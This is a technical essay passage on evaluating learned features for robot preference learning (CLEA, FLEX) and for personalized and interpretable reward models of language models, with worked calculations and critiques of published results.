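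A feature's frequency in the training data matters too. In the same experiments, features present in 10% of the inputs accounted for less variation than equally difficult ones present in half of them. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a related effect in language. When two uses of a word had the same meaning, their cosine similarity was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of the word's frequency. A word 1,000 times as common as another would therefore score about 0.1 lower, even though the meanings match equally well.

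The bias doesn't always favour the easy feature. In one test with pictures of single objects, shape accounted for more of the internal variation in a common type of image network than colour did, although the network learned colour faster. An engineer should therefore measure the bias by fitting a linear regression that predicts the learned features from a feature with known values, such as whether a video shows a map, and checking how much of the learned features' variation it explains. If maps explain 2% of the variation and layout explains 40%, the nearest examples will mostly reflect layout.

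### Testing with people

A similarity score takes little computation, so it can help an engineer discard poor feature sets early. Miller and colleagues accept such tests for methods in early development but argue that researchers eventually have to test explanations on people. They reviewed 17 papers on explainable AI from a workshop's reading list. Of the 14 that presented something to evaluate, only four used data on human behaviour.

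It is better to measure what people can do with an explanation than to ask only whether they liked it. Miller and colleagues cite research in which people disproportionately preferred simple explanations to more likely ones. "The robot likes going slowly" is simple, and an owner might be satisfied with it without noticing that the explanation leaves out the laptop.

One task is to predict the robot's choices. Participants see the explanation, then 20 pairs of behaviours, and say which of each pair the learned reward ranks higher. Someone who guesses has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. But participants can also do well by assuming that the robot shares their taste. Both the mug's owner and the faulty robot prefer the detour when the laptop is on the desk, so the owner could predict that choice without understanding the explanation. Pairs are informative when the owner and the robot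 disagree, such as a fast and a slow movement with no laptop nearby. The engineer can also reduce this problem by testing participants on a reward learned from somebody else.

The engineer could also ask people to name a feature. They see five behaviours that run from low to high on the feature and otherwise differ as little as possible, and they say what changes. People can usually think of an answer, so the engineer needs to test the name. A second group reads only the name and picks which of two new behaviours has more of it. If people given the name "how suddenly it moves" pick correctly 85% of the time, the name is useful. Repeating the exercise with a random mixture of features shows how well people do when there is probably nothing to name.

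Asking people to find a *planted error* comes closest to testing what explainability is for. The engineer trains one reward with the laptop feature and one without it, shows each participant an explanation of one of them, and asks whether anything is missing or wrong. False alarms matter as much as correct reports. If 80% of people report a fault in the reward without the feature and 70% report one in the reward with it, the explanation has mostly made people suspicious. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between reporting rates of 60% and 30%, the study needs about 42 people in each group.

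Finally, participants can try to correct the error, for example by demonstrating the missing feature or changing a weight. The engineer then retrains the reward and measures how much better it predicts participants' choices that were not used in training. For a fair test, the engineer compares this improvement with the improvement from people who spend the same time answering ordinary comparison questions. At 27 seconds per question, people can answer about 11 in five minutes, so five minutes of corrections should improve predictions more than those answers do.

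Some methods test the features without asking for an explanation. Bobu and colleagues describe interfaces that people use to carry out a task, with a display that depends on the robot's current features. If people can still do the task, the features probably contain what it requires. For the mug, the engineer could redraw each movement using only the learned features and ask the owner which of two movements passes closer to the laptop. If the owner can tell from the original recordings but not from the redrawn ones, either the features or the program that draws them has lost information about distance from the laptop.

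### Connecting features to words

Language could let a robot describe its features without making people guess from examples. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained features for robot arm movements together with features for sentences. Each training example contained two movements and a sentence describing how the second differed from the first, such as "move faster". The features were lists of numbers, and training encouraged the sentence's list to point in the same direction as the difference between the movements' lists.

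Suppose the two movements have features (0.2, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4), so the difference is (0.4, −0.1). If "move faster" corresponds to (1, 0) and "move lower" to (0, −1), multiplying the difference by each of these entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.4 for "faster" and 0.1 for "lower", so "faster" is the better description. Adding 10 to every feature of both movements wouldn't change the description, because it depends only on the difference between them.

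On new movements and sentences in two simulated worlds, the sentence pointed in broadly the right direction (a result above zero) 84.9% of the time in one and 82.9% in the other. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the robot could pick the *best* sentence. If a movement were slightly faster but mainly further from a bottle, "move faster" would still count as correct.

The sentences also came from a short list of hand-written features, such as speed, height and distance from an object. A language model rephrased these in hundreds of ways. The test therefore measures whether the learned features express things the researchers had already named. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited to feedback about objects in its training data, and that people often say vaguer things, such as "Be careful around that stove".

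They used the sentences to let people instruct the robot. In one study, ten people taught an arm to pick up a spoon near a pan, once by comparing movements and once by typing what the robot should do differently. Typing took 11.3% less time per question, including the time spent writing, and participants rated it 23.9% higher on average. They also rated the robot's best movement higher over the course of the session. However, eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, compared with six for language.

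These results show that words can teach preferences efficiently through learned features. They don't show whether participants understood the features, because the study measured their satisfaction and ratings of the robot's movements. To test understanding, the engineer could have the robot describe in a sentence how a second movement differs from the first, then give people the sentence and show them both movements without saying which came first. If the sentence describes the features accurately and in terms people understand, they should be able to work out the order.

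## Choosing between feature sets when the criteria disagree

An engineer who runs all four tests may find that different feature sets do best on different tests. This happened in the CLEA study, where Dennler and colleagues trained three versions of CLEA. They conclude that CLEA beats features learned without human input on all four criteria, but the winning version changes from one criterion to the next.

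### Three versions of CLEA side by side

In this table, accuracy stands for completeness, alignment with eight features for simplicity and minimality, and similarity to the nearest example for explainability. Higher is better for all three measures.

| Behaviour | Version | Accuracy on unseen choices | Alignment, 8 features | Similarity to nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | CLEA | 0.955 | 0.012 | 0.239 |
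| Video | CLEA+AE | 0.974 | 0.315 | 0.169 |
| Video | CLEA+VAE | 0.810 | 0.196 | 0.136 |
| Sound | CLEA | 0.887 | 0.058 | 0.248 |
| Sound | CLEA+AE | 0.949 | 0.260 | 0.250 |
| Sound | CLEA+VAE | 0.800 | 0.438 | 0.193 |
| Head movement | CLEA | 0.976 | 0.284 | 0.203 |
| Head movement | CLEA+AE | 0.979 | 0.079 | 0.198 |
| Head movement | CLEA+VAE | 0.936 | 0.009 | 0.307 |

No version has the best score on all three measures for any kind of behaviour. For sounds, CLEA+VAE is the least accurate version, but its features let the learner approach a person's preferences with the fewest questions. For videos, plain CLEA gives the closest examples but has almost no alignment. The same is true of CLEA+VAE for head movements.

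The claim that CLEA does better on every criterion holds for CLEA as a family of methods but not for any single feature set. With eight features, the plain variational autoencoder has alignments of 0.269 for videos, 0.234 for sounds and 0.207 for head movements. Each version of CLEA scores lower than the plain autoencoder for at least one of these kinds of behaviour. The plain autoencoder averages 0.237 over the three kinds, compared with 0.218 for CLEA+AE, 0.214 for CLEA+VAE and 0.118 for CLEA.

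Each kind of behaviour needs its own network, so an engineer can choose a version for each. But the engineer then has to compare the versions separately for each kind, and the published results are only of limited help with a new kind, such as arm movements.

### Which conflicts are real?

The accuracies in the table come from networks with 128 features and the alignments from networks with eight, so each row describes at least two different networks. The similarities probably come from the larger networks too. These are the alignments with 128 features:

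| Behaviour | CLEA | CLEA+AE | CLEA+VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.044 | 0.275 | 0.147 |
| Sound | 0.046 | 0.140 | 0.175 |
| Head movement | 0.217 | 0.147 | 0.377 |

The conflict for head movements now disappears because CLEA+VAE has both the best alignment and the best similarity, although its accuracy is about four percentage points lower. For sounds, CLEA+VAE's lead over CLEA+AE in alignment shrinks from 0.178 to 0.035. The conflict for videos remains, because plain CLEA still has the closest examples and the worst alignment.

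The two sets of alignment scores that Dennler and colleagues published also differ, but with eight features both rank the three versions in the same order, which is somewhat reassuring.

Giving more weight to people's later trials when training CLEA had no clear benefit overall, so we can treat the resulting networks as a rough repeat of the experiment and a harsher check on its results. For sounds, CLEA+AE now has both better alignment (0.373 against 0.279) and better accuracy (0.935 against 0.767), so the apparent trade-off between accuracy and number of questions disappears. For videos, plain CLEA again has the highest similarity (0.225) but the lowest alignment (0.011). For head movements with eight features, CLEA+VAE again has the highest similarity but the lowest alignment.

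Only the video conflict remains after both checks. Before giving up accuracy for fewer questions, an engineer should train several networks of the same size for each method and see whether the trade-off appears again.

### Why the criteria pull apart

Some conflict between the criteria is unavoidable. Suppose an engineer gives each of Kuri's 5,192 videos its own feature, which is 1 for that video and 0 for the others. A weighted sum of these features can produce any ranking of the videos, so the set is complete and a linear reward is enough. But the set has 5,192 dimensions, and the engineer learns nothing from an answer about two videos about the other 5,190.

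At the other extreme, the engineer could use one person's reward as the only feature. That set is as small as possible and predicts this person's preferences perfectly, but it may be useless for the next user. Useful feature sets lie between these extremes. In these sets, different behaviours share features, so an answer about one video is also evidence about others. This works only if the behaviours that share a feature have something in common that people care about.

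The training goals can also conflict. An autoencoder places the earlier gestures of fear and excitement close together because their joint positions are so similar, but CLEA's triplet loss separates them if people tend to try one and pass over the other. CLEA+AE has to satisfy both goals with the same features.

Dennler and colleagues use this case to explain why the extra goals often helped with videos and sounds but could interfere with head movements. The scores with eight features fit this explanation, since alignment for head movements falls from 0.284 with plain CLEA to 0.079 after adding the autoencoder's goal and 0.009 after adding the variational autoencoder's.

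If the conflict arises because the goals share a limited number of features, though, a larger feature set should reduce it, since some features could encode the joint positions and others the mood. CLEA+VAE fits this prediction, with higher alignment than plain CLEA at 16, 64 and 128 features, but CLEA+AE has lower alignment than plain CLEA at all five sizes. Limited space may therefore explain part of the conflict, but it can't explain all of it.

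The variational autoencoder's training objective also limits how much information the features can hold. This probably explains why CLEA+VAE is 15 to 16 percentage points less accurate than CLEA+AE for videos and sounds, but only four points less accurate for head movements, whose recordings are simpler. CLEA+VAE's advantage in alignment on sounds could be partly an artefact, since features with a bell-shaped distribution suit the way the study measured alignment.

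Dennler and colleagues say that only experiments can determine the best combination of goals, and they recommend judging the results by the four criteria. That is sensible, but an engineer also needs a rule for when the criteria disagree, as they do here.

### What better structure costs

Choosing a type of representation comes before choosing between feature sets. In their survey, Bobu and colleagues compare raw observations, lists of separate features, *embeddings* and graphs. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network learns jointly, so no single number has to mean anything. CLEA's features form an embedding, while the tilt and laptop features are separate. The last column of this table summarizes where they think each type requires work.

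| Representation | Does it contain what people care about? | Size | Can people interpret it? | Where the human effort goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Yes, if the sensors pick it up | Very large | No | Collecting large, varied data for each task |
| Feature list | It may lack something | Grows by one with each feature | Yes | Writing or teaching each feature |
| Embedding learned without human input | It may contain the wrong information | Small, set by the designer | Perhaps the designer can | Inventing a useful training goal |
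| Embedding learned with human input | More likely | Small, set by the designer | Perhaps the designer can | Answering questions or labelling examples |
| Graph | It may lack something | Objects plus the links between them | Yes | Defining and maintaining the objects and links |

A graph of the mug task might have nodes for the mug, the laptop, the table and the owner, and links such as "on top of" or "next to". A robot could use the graph to interpret an ambiguous command, and its owner could read it. But the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of objects. With one link per pair, four objects have six links and 20 objects have 190.

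Another type of graph breaks a task into smaller steps, which makes planning fast, but if a basic step fails, the graph may not contain enough information for the robot to recover. Researchers have reduced the work of building graphs by turning them into embeddings, but this makes them harder for people to interpret.

Bobu and colleagues conclude that better structure brings the robot's representation closer to the human one, but always requires more human effort. Attempts to avoid this effort tend to move it elsewhere. For example, an engineer can train a network on many related tasks so that it learns a new one quickly, but someone must choose tasks that represent what users will want. An engineer who trains an embedding without human labels must invent a training goal that happens to preserve what people care about.

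There is little evidence for this conclusion. Only three studies in the survey measured alignment in a comparable way, and none included graphs. In one study, features that people had taught the robot one at a time had about a third of the error of the raw observations. This advantage disappeared when the features were noisy, so extra effort helps only if it produces good features.

CLEA is a partial exception to the rule that better structure takes more effort. Each of the 25 designers spent about 11 minutes producing its training data, or 4.5 hours in total, but they would have spent that time customizing the robot anyway. Somebody still had to assemble a catalogue of more than 8,000 behaviours, with summaries clear enough for people to skim. Dennler and colleagues also expect people to explore less once they know the robot and have found behaviours they like, so an established product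 may generate little of this data.

### A procedure for choosing

An engineer can handle most disagreements in three steps:

1. Set a minimum accuracy on unseen choices, based on what an untrained network achieves.
2. Drop every feature set that another set beats on all counts, treating small differences as ties.
3. Rank the remaining sets by the cost that matters most in this application, such as questions, storage or the need for human review.

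Completeness gets a minimum because other advantages can't make up for a missing feature. A user can answer more questions if a set needs too many, but no number of answers can add information about the laptop if the features leave it out. A robot that optimizes its reward may then sacrifice whatever is missing.

A feature set should predict choices at least as accurately as the untrained network, allowing for measurement error, because the untrained network's accuracy shows how easy the choices are to predict. The set doesn't have to do better, since preferences that are easy to predict leave little room for improvement. The untrained network should also stay on the list of candidates because it needs no training.

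#### The procedure applied to CLEA

Dennler and colleagues show the untrained network's accuracy only in a chart, so this example relies on their corrected significance tests. CLEA and CLEA+AE both beat the untrained network for videos, and CLEA+AE also beats it for sounds. For head movements, no two methods differ significantly, so none of the three versions fails.

CLEA+VAE on sounds is the uncertain case. Its accuracy is 0.800, ten points below the 0.902 of a reward learned directly from the raw sounds. This suggests that the features have lost something people care about, or at least made it harder to learn. We'll keep the set for now.

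For the second step, we should treat accuracies within 0.01 of each other as ties, because the published figures for CLEA+AE differ by almost that much within the same paper. Alignments need a wider margin, perhaps 0.1, and we'll use 0.01 for similarities. With these margins, CLEA+AE eliminates CLEA+VAE for videos and plain CLEA for sounds. For head movements, plain CLEA eliminates CLEA+AE, whose only advantage is 0.003 in accuracy.

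| Behaviour | Remaining versions | If questions matter most | If human review matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | CLEA, CLEA+AE | CLEA+AE | CLEA |
| Sound | CLEA+AE, CLEA+VAE | CLEA+VAE, if its accuracy is acceptable | CLEA+AE |
| Head movement | CLEA, CLEA+VAE | CLEA | CLEA+VAE |

The untrained network remains a candidate for head movements, but its alignment for them is only 0.003 with eight features, so it should be excluded if questions matter.

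These choices apply to sets of eight features. With 128 features, CLEA+VAE is the choice for head movements whichever of the two criteria matters more. The last column is the least reliable, because similarity to an example is a weak substitute for asking people what they understood. If human review is the main concern, the engineer should test the remaining versions with planted errors.

The three versions are the same size, so storage doesn't help to choose between them. It matters when choosing the number of features and, much more, the type of reward. At four bytes per number, 128 features for all 8,184 behaviours in Kuri's catalogue take only about 4 megabytes. But a service with a million users would need about 400 gigabytes to store a neural reward for each user, compared with half a gigabyte for linear rewards on the same features.

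If the main concern is how many questions users must answer, one further test can decide between the feature sets. The engineer trains a linear reward on each remaining set, using as many answers as a real user will give, and measures its accuracy on new choices. For Kuri's sounds, that could mean comparing CLEA+AE and CLEA+VAE with eight features and 15 answers each. This test is more useful than either accuracy with a large neural reward or alignment alone, because it measures how accurate the predictions will be for a real user.

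When feature sets score nearly the same, other concerns can decide between them. Dennler and colleagues added random noise to the eight-feature sets to imitate a robot whose movements differ slightly from the plan. For sounds, the noise reduced CLEA+AE's performance the least, which is a reason to prefer it for a robot with a cheap speaker. Whatever the engineer chooses, the final scores should come from people whose answers were not used to make the choice.

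### Why not use a single weighted score?

A weighted score would be quicker, but the ranking can depend on the weights. For sounds, the three scores add up to 1.459 for CLEA+AE, 1.431 for CLEA+VAE and 1.193 for CLEA, so CLEA+AE ranks first. If alignment counts 16% more than the other two criteria, CLEA+VAE ranks first instead, and nobody can say whether alignment should count that much more.

The units matter as much as the weights. A common remedy is to rescale each measure so that the worst version scores 0 and the best scores 1. The totals for sounds are then 2.53 for CLEA+AE, 1.55 for CLEA and 1.00 for CLEA+VAE. CLEA+VAE was a close second before rescaling and is now last, though the measurements are the same. The result also depends on which versions are compared, since a new worst or best version would change the scale.

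A sum also lets a high score on one measure make up for a low one on another. If a feature set's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and its similarity score rises by 0.1, its total stays the same, even though it now mispredicts one choice in five instead of one in ten. A sum can also miss a good compromise. Suppose three sets score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two measures. No set beats another on both measures, but the balanced set never has the highest total, whatever positive weights are used.

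Weights are easier to defend when they convert everything into the same unit, such as the user's time. Suppose one feature set needs 15 questions and then makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, while another needs 60 questions and is wrong 5% of the time. At 27 seconds per question, the user spends about 7 minutes answering questions for the first set and 27 minutes for the second. If each wrong choice wastes half a minute, the second set saves time overall once the robot has made more than 270 choices. The half-minute figure is debatable, but the engineer can check it by measuring how much time wrong choices waste.

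### The same problem in language models

Researchers who study language models face a similar choice when they use *sparse autoencoders*. These networks describe a language model's internal state with thousands of features, only a few of which are non-zero at a time. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. The measures cover how well the features rebuild the original state, how easily another language model can describe them, and how cleanly they separate concepts.

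The ranking of designs depended on the measure. Matryoshka, a design that learns features at several levels of generality, reconstructed the state less well than two simpler designs. But it did best on five of the eight measures when between 40 and 200 features were active. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction, the usual measure, would have rejected it. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction and descriptions improved, but most designs became worse at separating concepts.

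The separation can fail through *feature absorption*. A network trained to keep few features active may learn one feature for pigs and another for "mammals except pigs". A robot could similarly learn one feature for closeness to the laptop and another for closeness to all other electronics. An owner who saw a few examples of the second feature might call it "electronics" and give it a negative weight, not realizing that the robot could still carry coffee over the laptop.

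Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining their measures into one score because users have different priorities, the measures differ in scale and noise, and any weights would be arbitrary. They recommend comparing designs at several levels of sparsity, since many scores change with the number of active features. An engineer comparing preference features should likewise vary the number of dimensions. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka's advantage on one test of separation appeared in a language model with 2 billion parameters but not in one with 160 million, so a choice that is right for one system may not be right for another.

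*CE-Bench* (2025) combines two measures of the features and a penalty based on sparsity into a single score for sparse autoencoders. The researchers tried several weights for the penalty and kept the one whose scores agreed best with the results of existing methods. This is less arbitrary than picking a weight by hand, and the score could be a quick substitute for a slower evaluation. But a score tuned this way reflects the priorities of the methods it imitates, and it can't show whether those priorities suit a new application.

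### When no feature set is good enough

If every candidate fails the minimum, or the only complete set is too large to use, the engineer has to change the features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* distinguishes three faults: a feature may be missing, irrelevant or at the wrong level of generality. Its method, FLEX, edits features in response to what the owner says and can correct all three faults.

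The experiments show why fixing one fault at a time isn't enough. In one simulated navigation task, the robot's features had all three faults. The researchers scored its route from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Only adds features | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and only removes features | 0.83 |
| Language model rewrites the whole set at once | 0.78 |
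| FLEX | 0.99 |

With a simulated robot arm, the researchers gave five corrections in a row and changed the objects on the table after each one. FLEX continued to perform well, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they added irrelevant features. A method that only adds features makes the feature set more complete but less minimal, and the robot eventually performs worse as a result.

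Twelve people also corrected the simulated arm in their own words. They gave FLEX significantly higher ratings for task performance, for understanding what they meant and for avoiding unintended consequences than they gave the method that only adds features. But the researchers had assigned the preferences and showed participants the ideal movement, so the study didn't test whether people notice what is missing from their own robot's features. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, but fails for unusual ones.

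FLEX needs features that a language model can name and write as code. An owner who dislikes the sounds that CLEA+VAE picks can't ask it to remove feature 17, because nobody knows what that feature means. If the engineer expects users' needs to change after the robot is sold, they have a reason to choose features that users can correct, even though these require a few more questions.

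## Applying the criteria to reward models for language models

Engineers who train language models also have to weigh features that predict well against features that people can read. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a behaviour is one written answer. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network called a *reward model* learns from their choices to score answers. The engineers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

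A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. The network turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers, the features, and the last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. Because training adjusts the features and weights together, the reward tends to suit the average rater, but it may not suit any particular person. Nobody can interpret the individual numbers, either. Some researchers respond by giving each person their own weights, and others replace the numbers with named qualities.

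### Shared features, personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, argue against using one reward for everyone when people disagree. If 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question, a model that always gives that answer disappoints the other 49% every time. Their alternative gives everyone the same features φ and each person h their own weights:

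r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) proposed almost the same model at about the same time.

To train the reward model, the engineer needs a rater ID on every comparison. The training program predicts each choice with the Bradley-Terry model, then adjusts the shared features and that rater's weights to improve the prediction. For a new person, it freezes the features and fits only that person's weights. Fitting the weights alone is easy, but learning features and weights together is unstable because a bad estimate of one distorts the other.

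Shenfeld and colleagues reduce this problem by starting training from better values. They build a table with a row for each rater, a column for each pair of answers, and a 1 or 0 for each choice. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to approximate the table as the product of two smaller ones, one with a few weights per rater and the other with a few features per pair. These weights and features are the starting values for training.

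Bose and colleagues also require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. With a single feature for length, this leaves only one possible reward, in which longer is better. To serve people who like brevity, the set needs a second feature that is highest for short answers. If people's tastes run in every direction, replacing d features with unrestricted weights takes at least d + 1 features under this rule, so comparisons of dimension across methods should account for the difference.

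### How many comparisons a new person must give

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated people. They wrote formulas for 13 properties of an answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated person likes or dislikes each property, which allows 8,192 different people. A language model with 2 billion parameters learned 32 features from the choices of 60 of them, without access to the formulas. The model then predicted the choices of 500 new people:

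| Comparisons from the new person | Accuracy on other choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 90 | 79% |

A single reward shared by everyone scored 63%, so a person who gives five comparisons or fewer would be better off with it. The figure for 30 comparisons is uncertain by about eight points either way. Comparing answers takes longer than comparing sounds. At 250 words a minute, reading two 250-word answers takes two minutes, so 30 comparisons would take an hour.

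The simulated people make no mistakes, so with complete features the accuracy should approach 100% as comparisons are added. But it rises by only about one percentage point between 50 and 90 comparisons. Either the features are incomplete or the program didn't fit the weights well. Because the experimenters know the 13 true properties, they could use the recovery test described earlier to see which ones are missing. Synonyms and antonyms are the most likely to be missing, since Barreto and colleagues expected properties that depend on meaning to be the hardest to learn.

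Barreto and colleagues also fitted personal weights to the 1,024 internal numbers of an ordinary reward model, trained without information about who made each choice. With ten comparisons, this scored 63%, the same as the shared reward. They suggest that such features can't capture how people differ. But ten comparisons are very few for fitting 1,024 weights, so the features might contain the information in a form that takes too many comparisons to find. In that case, the features would fail on simplicity rather than completeness. Fitting the weights to thousands of simulated choices would show which explanation is right.

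Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance after reading ten of a person's choices. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so this result may be out of date.

### Who has to supply the training data

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's error on the training data can differ from its error for the whole population. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the main term is proportional to

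√((a/n + b) / m)

Here a is how much the error varies across one person's choices, and b is how much the average error varies between people. Increasing n shrinks only a/n, so more answers from the same raters can't remove the uncertainty about everyone else. Suppose a and b are equal and the engineer can afford 6,000 comparisons. This term is about three times smaller with ten comparisons from each of 600 raters than with 100 from each of 60.

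A later comparison shows how misleading it can be to test features on the people who supplied the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) retested the earlier methods on PersonalLLM, a dataset that uses the scores of ten reward models in place of people's opinions. These are the accuracies in the setting with the most varied preferences:

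| Method | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Bose and colleagues | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| The 2026 paper's own method | 95.6% | 95.1% |

Shenfeld and colleagues' method scores four points higher than the shared reward for people in the training data, but nine points lower for new people. The features may fit the original raters too closely, or the new people may have given too few answers to estimate their weights. Researchers who didn't design the new method still need to confirm its lead.

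The shared reward's 90% also shows that these simulated people agree about most answers. Barreto and colleagues found the same agreement when they used reward models to stand in for people, so they dropped every example in which two or fewer of the models disagreed with the majority. On the remaining examples, their model matched or beat the shared reward in most cases. Accuracy on the examples people disagree about is the better measure of personal features, just as improvement over an untrained network is the better measure of robot features.

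Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method on real people. The method finds where it is most uncertain about a person's weights, then has the language model write two answers whose differences will help reduce that uncertainty when the person chooses between them. After 10 to 20 questions, it steers the model towards answers with a high personal reward. People preferred these to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. This is encouraging, but people may have preferred the answers because they were better in general, rather than because they were personalised. Also showing people answers tuned to someone else's weights would help distinguish these explanations.

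### Shared features have no fixed meaning

Barreto and colleagues suggest that each learned feature can be read as a criterion people use. But Shenfeld and colleagues point out that many different sets of features can produce the same rewards.

For example, an answer's brevity and warmth can be replaced by their sum and difference, as in feature set B earlier. A person with weights of 3 and 1 on the original features has weights of 2 and 1 on the new ones, and makes the same choices. Both sets fit those choices equally well, so training may produce features that mix several qualities. Shenfeld and colleagues penalize large weights, which fixes the scale of the features but doesn't prevent this mixing. An engineer who names the features one by one may therefore get different names each time the network is retrained. It would be safer to translate the whole set into named qualities, or to add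 features with known meanings. Barreto and colleagues mention safety and factuality as features that could be added.

Having too many features can cause another problem for this kind of model. If there are as many features as raters, the network can give each rater a private feature. Barreto and colleagues warn that the model may then amount to a separate reward for each rater and be of little use for a new person. In their tests, accuracy held up with 128 features and 60 raters, so this needn't happen. An engineer can check for it by counting how many raters give each feature a substantial weight.

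### Finding features in preference data and naming them

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for readable features from the start. They use a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Karvonen and colleagues compared, but with only 32 features instead of thousands. Their method has four steps:

1. Use a standard text model to turn each answer into 1,536 numbers, then subtract one answer's numbers from the other's.
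2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild this difference from 32 features, with about four of them non-zero for each pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs with large values of a feature and ask it to describe how the answers differ.
4. Fit a linear reward that predicts people's choices from the features.

The first three steps don't use people's choices, so they show what a dataset can measure before anyone pays for comparisons. If the two answers in every pair are equally formal, people's choices can't show whether they prefer formal answers.

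Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. In one from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, an answer's chance of winning falls by 31 percentage points if it refuses the request. In another, called Community Alignment, it falls by 34 points if the answer emphasizes sustainability. The people in that dataset are mostly politically centrist or left-leaning, so the researchers doubt that they dislike the subject, and the prompts seem to have been unrelated to it. A weighted sum of features gives this feature the same weight for every prompt, so the reward would also penalize sustainability when the user asks about it. Fixing this requires a feature for whether the topic is relevant to the prompt.

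To measure completeness, they used *AUC*, the chance that the model rates a first-answer win as more likely for a random pair where the first answer won than for a random pair where it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The 32 features averaged 0.672, and a black-box reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766. By their calculation, the features recover 67% of the black-box model's gain over guessing. Dividing the two average gains gives 65%, so they probably calculated the share for each dataset and then averaged the shares.

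The features also recover 84% of the gain from a linear reward on the original 1,536 numbers. Together, these figures imply that the 1,536 numbers recover about 80% of the black-box model's gain. So more of the gain is lost before the sparse autoencoder than inside it, either because the text model omits some information or because a linear reward can't use it. Fitting a neural reward to the 1,536 numbers and to the 32 features would help locate the loss.

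Readable features also let an engineer choose what to personalize. People differed most on whether they preferred paragraphs or bullet points in an answer. Most preferred bullet points, but the model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each person their own weight for this one feature raised AUC by up to 1.1 percentage points after 16 conversations. The gain is small, but personalizing only this feature leaves people's political opinions out of the reward.

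### Names that sound right

Movva and colleagues ran a version of the naming test described earlier, with a second language model instead of people. For each name, this model judged which answer in each of 300 new pairs fitted the name better. The *fidelity* of a name is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's values.

Fidelity averaged 0.33, so a typical name accounts for about 11% of the variation in its feature. This was clearly better than the 0.13 for principal components, a standard way of compressing data. Fidelity was limited partly because the judgments allow only three values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 names passed a significance test, but with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a name can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for 3% of the variation.

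The test is lenient in two other ways. The researchers tried five names for each feature and kept the one with the highest fidelity on these pairs. If all five were equally good and their errors were independent, choosing the best would raise the score by about 0.07. They also tested each name only on pairs where the feature was non-zero. If a feature responds to emojis in headings but is named "uses emojis", the name will fail on pairs with emojis elsewhere, which the test leaves out. The engineer should therefore test the chosen name on fresh pairs, including some where the feature is zero.

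Asking people whether a name is clear doesn't catch these faults. Three machine learning researchers rated the wording of 47 names of predictive features, but didn't judge whether the names matched the features. By their median rating, every name was clear.

The same caution applies to other reward models built on sparse autoencoders. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o names features from the texts that activate them, and one name covers calculations, programming and mathematical reasoning. A feature that responds only to numbered steps might get the same name if most of the texts that activated it were mathematical. *SparseRM* (2025) links four of ten features used to predict truthfulness to judging whether statements are correct. Another is named "Concluding or summarizing statements", and its connection with truthfulness is less clear.

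Changing the data gives stronger evidence that a feature's name is right. Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature's name to decide which examples to correct. They took the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest values of that feature and swapped the winners and losers. A reward model trained on the original data got 8.9% of a set of safety questions right, where guessing would get 25%. A model trained on the swapped data got 46.2%, and its other scores were nearly the same.

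### One concept, several features

As a sparse autoencoder grows, it may divide one concept among several features. "Uses emojis" could become separate features for emojis in headings, in lists and at the ends of sentences. This *feature splitting* makes a new person's weights harder to learn. Suppose a person compares 20 pairs of responses, and emoji use differs in 40% of pairs. About eight answers give information about a single emoji feature, but if it splits into four equally common ones, only about two answers give information about each.

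Splitting also hides what matters, because each part may have too little effect to appear among the most important features.

Movva and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16 to 128 features. Going from 32 to 128 lowered the share of features with both a valid name and a distinct meaning from 39% to 29%, and didn't improve predictions. Elsewhere, they report 18 out of 32 (56%) for what seems to be the same measure, so the exact level is uncertain. The number of distinct features can still grow while their share falls, as it did on Community Alignment, where it rose from 24 to 72. An engineer who wants a catalogue of everything that varies might therefore choose 128, but 32 is better for learning a new person's weights quickly.

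Changing the autoencoder's design can prevent some splitting. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't allow negative values, so they learned one feature for "the first answer has more emojis" and another for "the second answer has more emojis". Allowing negative values merged the two. Movva and colleagues also used the Matryoshka design, which trains the first eight features to rebuild the difference without the others, encouraging them to represent broad concepts.

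They compared the meanings of the features' names to judge whether the features were distinct. Two features with different names can rise and fall together, so the earlier check for redundancy is still needed.

### Answer length

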